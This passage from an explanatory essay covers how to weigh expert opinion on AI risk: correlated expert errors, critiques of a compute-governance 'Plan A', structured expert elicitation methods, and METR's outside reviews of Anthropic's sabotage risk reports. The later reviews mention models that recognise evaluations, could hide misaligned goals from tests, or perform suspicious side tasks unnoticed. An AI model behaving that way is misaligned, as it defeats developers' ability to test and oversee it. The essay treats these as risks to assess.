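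Different expectations about the more distant future explained much more. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. So the sceptics also thought AI could be harmful, but they mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, and they wanted stronger evidence before believing in an unprecedented disaster.

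The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is. It does suggest that another debate, or another year of test results, won't necessarily produce a consensus. People who accept the same measurement of AI's research ability still disagree about what it implies for the economy and society, so METR (2025) worked with the institute to find where 8 experts and 10 superforecasters disagreed most. They asked the participants what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments.

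### When another supporter adds something

Goldman uses probability theory to question whether readers should count the experts on each side when argument doesn't settle a question. A second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that expert was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says would agree either way, so even a thousand such disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own statement.

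The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied that real people rarely follow others so uncritically. Someone who relies on a colleague's opinion has usually considered whether the colleague is trustworthy, and would notice some kinds of mistakes. Goldman's test allows for this, because it requires only that agreement be somewhat more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds and hears an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time endorse a claim. The reader should then be 80 per cent confident in it. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same conclusion, that confidence should rise to 94 per cent, but if a disciple of the first expert agrees, it should stay at 80. Suppose instead that the second person is a colleague who has checked part of the first expert's work, and who would endorse the conclusion 90 per cent of the time if it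 were right and 60 per cent of the time if it were wrong. The colleague's agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 80 to about 86 per cent.

A group can fail Goldman's test even when every member thinks independently. People who conclude that misaligned AI is a fantasy rarely take jobs in AI safety, and people who expect AI progress to stall rarely join a leading AI company. A count of opinions inside either group therefore partly reflects who chose to join.

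### Why twenty experts can count as two

For numerical estimates, such as a date, there is a formula for how much a crowd is worth. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If one expert's error has variance *s*², the error of their average has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

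*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of experts can't exceed 1/*r*, however many sign a letter. Adding a twenty-first colleague to the group of 20 raises the effective number by less than 0.01. Adding an equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to the group's, can raise it from 1.9 to 2.9. To get this increase, the reader has to give the outsider about a third of the total weight. A simple average of all 21 would raise the effective number to only 2.1.

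In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Chemists agree about the boiling point of water because they are right, so their agreement isn't evidence that they copied one another. Nobody can measure *r* for a question whose answer isn't known yet, so a reader has to guess it from the experts' past mistakes and from what they have in common.

### What ties experts' errors together

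Past mistakes suggest that experts' errors about AI are highly correlated. Most of the forecasters whose records Todd examined had underestimated progress. In a smaller example from the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which made both forecasts look too cautious.

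Forecasts also tend to change together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that everyone in its collection who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas in 2025 only Todd had done so. Better models are an obvious reason, and people who respond to the same good evidence ought to move the same way. But the blogger who compiled the forecasts also treats other people's revisions as a hint about which way to revise next. If many forecasters do that, one person's revision can prompt others to revise, and that person can then mistake their revisions for independent confirmation.

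Such loops form easily because the AI safety field is small. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has supported both Redwood Research and the Forecasting Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky helped found Open Philanthropy, and Tom Davidson, one of Plan A's main critics, used to work there. Much of the argument about Plan A took place on LessWrong, a forum run by Lightcone, whose staff spent months helping produce the plan. A funder affects which researchers can afford to work on a question, and a forum affects which arguments they have all read, but this doesn't mean that anyone tells researchers what to think.

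Company staff share other things, such as unpublished results and their employer's interpretation of them. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to people directly because many ideas exist only in conversations, including over lunch at AI companies and shared offices. Several interviewees thought the field was too insular or had too little independent thought. The interviewer asked interviewees to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others, which is useful to ask of any expert. It also helps to ask which measurement, calculation or person an opinion depends on, since two experts who name the same one provide only slightly more evidence than one expert would.

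Even a survey of hundreds of careful respondents can give people a shared error if someone misreads the answers. After the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its panel, titotal showed that the institute's report had misinterpreted a question asking panellists to predict what others would judge. The institute corrected the report, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* records.

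### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Plan A holds back new algorithms from about 2030 but lets data centres keep growing. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, the research group where he works, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. His main worry is that if the deal broke, whoever resumed the race would have far more compute than anyone has today.

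He starts from the authors' own figures, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI research about five times faster. Progress after a collapse would therefore be 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. An advance to superintelligence that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that cheated could also use every algorithm that companies had published and regulators had banned. If one secret project could win within a week, every other country would be tempted to cheat first.

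Davidson had already raised this objection when he commented on a draft. The authors' answer is mutually assured compute destruction, the plan's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. In the discussion after the plan's launch, the AI Futures Project explained that, with this threat in place, it would rather see progress come from more compute than from new algorithms. Davidson agrees that this has a real advantage, because developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text. Otherwise, they may have to rely on smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read.

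So the dispute is largely about the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect cheating within hours, or that a country could destroy the data centres before the cheat defended them or copied out its models. He doubts most that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking, but here a country would have to strike knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could soon rebuild.

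China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario for 2040, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States. Each country also keeps a reserve in storage, in proportion to the compute it had before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. If all compute outside the reserves were destroyed, China would fall from about half of America's compute to a tenth.

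The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* fears nearly the opposite, that a country might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if its economy came to depend less on chips than America's. Davidson's figures suggest that the United States could be tempted too, since general destruction would multiply its lead. Both fears could be justified, because a government could be too reluctant to strike when a rival cheats and too willing when it sees an advantage.

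### Checking the numbers first

Before choosing a side, a reader can check how much the argument depends on Davidson's figure of 600. The authors' 80 per cent interval for the effect of a tenfold change in compute was 3.5 to 8. The low end gives a speedup of about 150 times by 2040, and the high end about 4,000. They made this estimate for projects with too little compute, and it may not hold for those with a huge surplus.

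A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong raised a more basic problem, that extra compute doesn't shorten every wait in research. If a trial takes a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it on the first day. Another commenter made a similar point about current models, which generate ideas much faster than people but can learn difficult new skills only through slow retraining. Suppose 5 per cent of a year's work is waiting that can't be shortened. Even if everything else goes 600 times faster, the work still takes about 19 days.

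The correction is large, but Davidson's argument still holds, because nineteen days is very little time for two governments to establish that someone has cheated and decide whether to wreck their own economies. More importantly, Davidson and the paper use the same rule for how compute affects research, so their agreement that a collapse would be fast is closer to one opinion than two.

Davidson also says that how much his objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If extinction were already 99 per cent likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any sudden advance, the stored compute could make things much worse. The worried and sceptical groups in the institute's study could accept all of his reasoning and still disagree about how much it counts against the plan.

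He leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. If that goes badly, they can add data centres later, whereas few governments would agree to demolish data centres they already have. But he isn't sure, and he is sympathetic to Plan A overall. One reader at Forethought replied that good monitoring of compute would solve most of the problems he describes, and that algorithms are harder to predict and govern. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive, and *Additional research for Plan A* uses it as an example of why someone should work out variants of the plan in the same detail.

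### Which parts another expert could settle

| Disagreement | Kind | What another expert could add |
|---|---|---|
| How much extra compute speeds up research | Factual | A lot, with new measurements; very little by reusing the authors' rule |
| How quickly inspectors could detect cheating and disable chips | Technical | A lot, because specialists can build the equipment and attack it |
| Whether large models with readable reasoning are safer | Technical | Something, from experiments on today's models |
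| Whether a government would carry out the threat | Factual | Little, because there are hardly any comparable cases |
| How much certain economic loss to accept to avoid a possible catastrophe | Value | Nothing beyond an estimate of the loss |
| Whether Chinese dominance would be worse than an AI takeover | Value | Nothing beyond a description of each |

A reader who can consult only one more person should probably choose a chip-security engineer with no ties to either side. Davidson says he isn't an expert on verification, so a specialist could easily improve on his doubts about detection. If the engineer showed that chips reliably stop working within minutes of a violation, Davidson's first two doubts would mostly disappear. If a team of testers kept defeating the equipment, there would be little need to ask whether governments were willing to use the threat.

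Tetlock's results suggest that another political scientist would help less with the question of will. Davidson proposes avoiding the question by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. Engineers could test how often such a system would raise a false alarm, but they have no special authority on whether any rate is low enough to let a machine start a war.

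Many disagreements combine facts and values in this way. Davidson thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, which he believes would probably lead to a global dictatorship. Suppose experts agreed that the plan lowers the first risk by 10 percentage points and raises the second by 3. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should favour the plan on those grounds, but someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more than about three and a third times as bad as an AI takeover should oppose it. Hearing from another China specialist would give neither of them a reason to change their mind.

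## Running a structured panel of experts

A government department or foundation can pay a panel of experts to give estimates on a critical claim under fixed rules, instead of relying on opinions that experts have already published. This practice is called structured expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, and scientists used it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The rules can't create knowledge that nobody has, but they can prevent some common causes of bad estimates, such as vague questions, deference to the most senior person, and ranges that are much too narrow.

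### Wording a question that can be settled

Plan A claims that equipment for monitoring AI chips could be ready in one to two years. "Ready" could mean a working prototype or a device that a hostile government can't defeat, so two experts could give different dates while agreeing about the engineering. It would be better to ask for a number that someone could eventually check, such as the number of months between a government first funding the work and a device surviving four weeks of attack by a hired team of testers.

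*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop whose organisers took unusual care to define their question. They wanted to know whether the American government would lead the project that first builds very powerful AI. They defined "very powerful" as able to make research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. To test this, some research teams would work for ten weeks without the system and others for one week with it, and judges who didn't know which teams had used it would compare the results. The government would count as leading only if it both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model, so buying a model that a company had already built wouldn't count. Participants were told to assume that someone in the United States would build the first such system by the end of 2035, so they didn't have to forecast that too.

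In making their question precise enough to settle, the organisers ended up with one that wasn't quite the most important for policy. Several workshop participants thought the government might care more about some later, more dramatic ability than about a tenfold speed-up.

### Choosing the panel

Credentials help organisers find candidates, but the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues suggest that an expert's standing only weakly predicts accuracy. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say the main requirement is that a person can understand the question. They advise organisers to work hard to recruit people of varied ages, backgrounds and specialisms. They suggest 10 to 20 participants, but note that having more than about a dozen improves the group's answers very little.

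For the government-project question, the organisers listed 82 names and invited 26 people, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. The forecasters had practice estimating probabilities, and the policy experts knew how the federal government works. A panel on chip monitoring might combine chip designers, professional hardware hackers, a former arms inspector and two or three forecasters. At least one panel member should already doubt the claim.

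### Private estimates, then reasons, then private estimates again

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In the first round, each expert works alone and answers four questions about a quantity, in this order: its lowest plausible value, its highest plausible value, the expert's best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes first stops people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side.

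Experts choose their own level of confidence, because they are less overconfident when they set it themselves than when someone asks for a range of fixed certainty. The organisers then have to put the ranges on a common scale. Suppose an engineer says the chip monitor will take between 9 and 30 months, with a best guess of 18, and is 60 per cent sure of the range. To turn this into an 80 per cent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 6 to 34 months.

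The organisers then show everyone the estimates and reasons under code names and lead a discussion. They ask what could make the number much higher or lower, and they don't push for agreement. Afterwards, each expert gives a final estimate in private.

In one exercise that Hemming and colleagues describe, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first estimates averaged 10.16, although all but one person had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the one with the very high estimate, and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Much of that improvement came from correcting the one very high estimate, which would have had little effect on the median.

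Discussion is better at exposing misunderstandings than at changing minds. In the government-project workshop, discussion revealed that several people had missed that a question about military control assumed a government project already existed. Between rounds, the organisers showed participants how often the government had led innovation in 35 past American cases, from 23 per cent for earlier AI developments to 78 per cent for very expensive projects. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of these figures, but mostly by small amounts, and the first estimates still accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones.

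### Combining the answers and publishing the spread

The average final estimate was a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would be first. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. Participants also estimated the chance of each of five ways this could happen: a consortium of laboratories (14 per cent), a single contractor (9), a government laboratory (4), nationalisation partway through (4) and legal compulsion (3). These add up to 34, as they should. Seven of the eleven people gave parts that matched their total exactly, and only one was out by more than a point. Such checks take little effort and catch people who give numbers without thinking about what they mean.

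The workshop's average 90 per cent range was 11 to 61 per cent, which is wide but still hides some of the disagreement. The two participants with the lowest estimates ended with ranges of 0 to 35 and 1 to 40. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) explains why averaging the ends of ranges can mislead. If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which neither believes. It is better to average the probabilities, which here puts half the chance between 0 and 1 and half between 10 and 11.

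IDEA panels usually average the lower and upper ends of the experts' ranges because this is simple, though the practical guide acknowledges newer studies in which this did badly. The guide also recommends publishing every expert's final estimate next to the average, so that readers can see whether a middling figure comes from general uncertainty or from disagreement between two groups.

The guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for collecting the answers.

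### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Delphi, the oldest of the common methods, dates from the mid-twentieth century. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. IDEA is a variant with open discussion and only two rounds of estimates. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

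| Method | What it controls for | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Deference and pressure from dominant people | Experts may drift together without good reason; little chance to question each other |
| IDEA | Deference, misread questions and evidence that only some experts know | Usually gives good and bad judges equal weight |
| Cooke's classical model | Overconfidence and differences in skill | Needs suitable test questions and a skilled analyst |

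Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared these methods and two others for use in healthcare. They found that Delphi studies have defined consensus as anything from 51 to 80 per cent agreement, and they warn that seeking consensus can make a group look more certain than its members are. They think Delphi suits decisions that many people have to accept, such as public health policy, but they prefer methods that preserve disagreements when the purpose is to learn how uncertain a claim is. Panels usually have that purpose when they assess a critical claim in a safety plan, which favours IDEA or Cooke's model. Organisers can also combine the two by adding test questions to an IDEA panel.

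### How Cooke's score works

Experts in a classical-model study answer the questions the organisers care about, and typically ten or more test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are sound, the intervals should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

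With ten questions, three experts might do as follows:

| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

To get the score, write *pᵢ* for the share of answers that should fall in each interval and *sᵢ* for the share that did. The gap between them is

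*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

For Ana this is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. For Carl it is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45), or about 1.36. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 0.89 for Ana and 27.3 for Carl. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this quantity roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck, do at least as badly:

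score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*NI*)

A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as Ben about one time in ten, and as badly as Carl about five times in a million. Carl's 90 per cent ranges missed the true answer on eight of the ten questions. Ana's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval has to be a whole number.

This score alone would reward people for being vague. Someone who gave absurdly wide ranges might catch all ten answers, five on each side of the middle value, and would score 0.55. Cooke therefore multiplies it by an information score, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 per cent range. The weight is

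weight = score × information, if the score is at least *α*; otherwise 0

Suppose the information scores are 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for Carl, who gave the narrowest ranges. Their raw weights are 0.83, 0.20 and 0.000016, so Ana gets 80 per cent of the total weight, Ben 20 per cent and Carl practically nothing. Carl's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor calibration, because calibration scores differ by factors of thousands while information scores differ by small multiples. The analyst chooses the cut-off *α* by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

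### Whether weighting beats a plain average

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighted and unweighted panels in 33 studies. On the test questions used to set the weights, the weighted panels did better in all but one study. Using the same questions to set the weights and to test the panels can favour weighting, so a fairer comparison sets the weights with some of the questions and tests the panels on the rest.

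The early comparisons of this kind gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers used the same approach. Weighting did significantly better in the analysis of 28 studies, but not in the analysis of 40. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against weighting. If an expert did very badly on a question, removing it raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to predict the answer to that question.

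Colson and Cooke instead used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and weighting did better in 42 of them.

Winning here means having a higher product of calibration and information. The weighted panels averaged 0.43 on calibration and the unweighted ones 0.54, both close to the 0.5 that a perfect forecaster would average. The weighted panels won because their ranges were much narrower. Someone planning for a disaster, who mainly wants to avoid surprises, could reasonably prefer the unweighted panels' wider ranges.

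The results for best guesses also favor Cooke's weighting less than they first appear to. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's best weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full probabilities with equal weights. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the weights themselves reduced errors by a factor of only about 1.13. Asking for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no test questions, accounted for most of the improvement.

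Cooke and colleagues have better evidence that experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who could differ only by luck. If the real experts also differed only by luck, about 2 or 3 of the 49 panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5 per cent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. About three quarters of the 530 experts also failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

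Cooke invented the method and helped run both favourable comparisons, though the data are public. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried his weights on an IDEA panel about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that weighting can improve a panel's judgements but that nobody can be sure beforehand that it will.

### Panels on AI risk

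Many surveys of AI experts don't produce estimates that anyone could score. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help, and 62 to 87 per cent said the same of outside audits before a model's release. At least 91 per cent thought each measure was technically feasible.

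This is a useful shortlist, but the experts' agreement that a measure would work doesn't show how well it would work. They were also asked to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Those are the conditions most likely to fail. Only about 8 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical obstacles.

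Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did ask for probabilities. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10 per cent and all 24 remained above 5 per cent.

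The definition of catastrophe makes these figures hard to use. It included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold, so two experts could give the same probability while imagining completely different events. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps to make a bioweapon, for example, could belong in at least two. If the risks were independent, the figures would imply a chance of roughly 90 per cent or more that at least one of them causes a catastrophe within five years. If they overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Asking the experts for this combined probability as well would have shown which they meant. Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

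A narrower approach is to ask experts to link a test result to a specific harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this with an IDEA panel on one step of a cyberattack. They told the experts that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware 25 per cent of the time without AI, then showed them five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. The panel estimated 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Today's models are far more capable, so the second range is now the relevant one.

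Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts to the pilot. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered everything. The organisers then threw out the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts still disagreed widely, and they had only 15 minutes for each task.

Giving experts more time makes a panel more demanding to run. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses with ten uncertain factors. Experts had to estimate each factor at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 sets of estimates and reasons per person, over at least two rounds. This process takes weeks or months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a similar procedure, in which organisers focus discussion on the factors where experts disagree most.

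Some researchers hope that language models can take the experts' place. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a Delphi panel of models to estimate how likely the claims in a safety case are to be true, because other people could then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers a way to evaluate such panels. Repeating the exercise would show whether the estimate is stable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Copies of one model also share most of their errors. Models are easier to test than experts, because they can answer thousands of questions overnight, while a busy expert may agree to answer ten. The organisers would need questions whose answers weren't in the models' training data.

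### Events that have never happened

Every comparison of weighted and plain averages has checked whether success on some test questions carries over to other test questions. It is much harder to check whether it carries over to the questions the panel met to answer because, as Colson and Cooke point out, organisers rarely learn the answers to those. This may not matter much for a volcano, because test questions about past eruptions involve the same physics as the next eruption. An AI system smarter than its overseers would differ much more from anything that has already happened.

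Good test questions draw on the same knowledge as the main ones and are neither easy to guess nor impossible, according to the 2020 study by Hemming and colleagues. They should ideally concern future events. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for relevant unpublished measurements. For the chip monitor, organisers could ask how long earlier security chips lasted before someone broke them, or how many planted faults a team of testers found in an unpublished trial. They could also ask about tests due to finish in the next few months and wait for the results.

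Organisers would struggle to think of ten such questions about whether a treaty between rival powers will survive for a decade, or whether a much more capable model is deceiving its developer. They could ask about today's AI systems instead, but then the most weight would go to whoever knows those systems best. That person may be no better than the others at judging systems that don't exist yet, and the weights would make the result look more scientific than it is.

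Cooke's test scores experts on their 5, 50 and 95 per cent points, so a good score is very little evidence that an expert can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. An assessor would need thousands of forecasts of 1 in 1,000, with known outcomes, to check whether those events happen that rarely, and no expert on AI catastrophe has made that many.

Organisers can still divide a claim into parts and test experts on the parts that allow it. A panel on Plan A could use Cooke's weights to estimate how long the monitoring device will take to build. To estimate the chance that a government would act on the device's warning, the panel would do better to weight everyone equally, publish each estimate with its reasons, and state that nobody has tested the experts on such questions.

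## Reading an outside review of a developer's safety claims

A panel of experts usually knows no more about a company's unreleased models than the company has published. An outside reviewer may see more, such as internal test results or the full version of a risk report, and may be able to question the staff who wrote it. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and in all five it agreed that the risk was low. The five verdicts don't deserve equal weight, because METR had far more access for some than for others, and in one it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

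### What to look for first

How much readers can learn from an outside review depends on what the reviewer saw and who controlled the text. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find contradictions in it but can't tell whether the company left out a bad result. If the company could veto the review, readers see only the reviews it was willing to release, so even an unused veto matters. A right to redact does less harm if the reviewer can tell readers that something is missing and whether it affected the verdict.

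How the reviewer was paid and how long the review took are usually easier to find out. A reviewer who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient, and free use of the company's models is worth money too. The time spent limits how much the reviewer could have checked. Readers most often overlook whether the verdict is about the company's conclusion or its argument. A reviewer can believe that a model is safe but that the company hasn't shown it.

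In September 2026 METR (2026) answered most of these questions at the top of a short summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5. Under an unpaid agreement, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR also said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model before its release could easily assume it had done both.

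METR's five reviews of the risk reports compare as follows:

| Review | What METR saw | Control over publication | Does METR agree that risk is low? | Does the argument show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, staff interviews | METR commented publicly on Anthropic's cuts to the report | Yes | Mostly |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | METR commented publicly on the five cuts | Yes | Yes overall, but several claims are weak |
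| May 2026 | The report and some unpublished material | METR reviewed the original and a revised version | Yes | No |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Yes, as a best guess | Not well enough to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could say when it mattered | Yes, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold | The public wording understated the speed-up |

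### The first two reviews

For the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of its own internal review and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions METR expected its verdict to depend on, which it asked Anthropic to confirm. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents.

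METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: how much was cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. Two cuts affected METR's assessment. They removed an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

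An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime. The public got a better report, but it made Anthropic's unaided work look stronger than it was. METR dealt with this in its next two reviews by publishing separate assessments of the report it first received and the revised version. It recommended that readers use the first assessment, which is better for judging a developer because it shows what the company would have published without help.

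In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each claim separately for the clarity of the evidence, the strength of the reasoning and METR's own agreement. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found significant faults in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four general claims. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of them, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

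METR had two major objections. First, models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected its results. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so the tests could have missed more. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, mainly a small survey of employees that METR doubted would catch a worrying new ability.

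Private answers from Anthropic changed some of these ratings, and not always in its favour. METR learned, for example, that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This information, which readers of the public report did not have, made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

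Part of METR's confidence came from outside the report. By March the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks, and METR wrote that the absence of major incidents made it more sure of its verdict.

### May 2026: the right conclusion from weak evidence

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, covers the same model. Anthropic had argued in February that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Much of its evidence was again a survey of staff. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted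 one missing answer as a "no".

METR said it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely on the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. In its updated review, which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, METR still found the argument inadequate.

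By May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but had found Anthropic's argument too weak to establish it. An accurate news report that mentioned only the agreement would have been enough for someone who wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. It would have misled anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report, because when a company decides whether to release a new model, there are no months of harmless public use to consider, only the company's argument.

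METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, which was the main question by November.

### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

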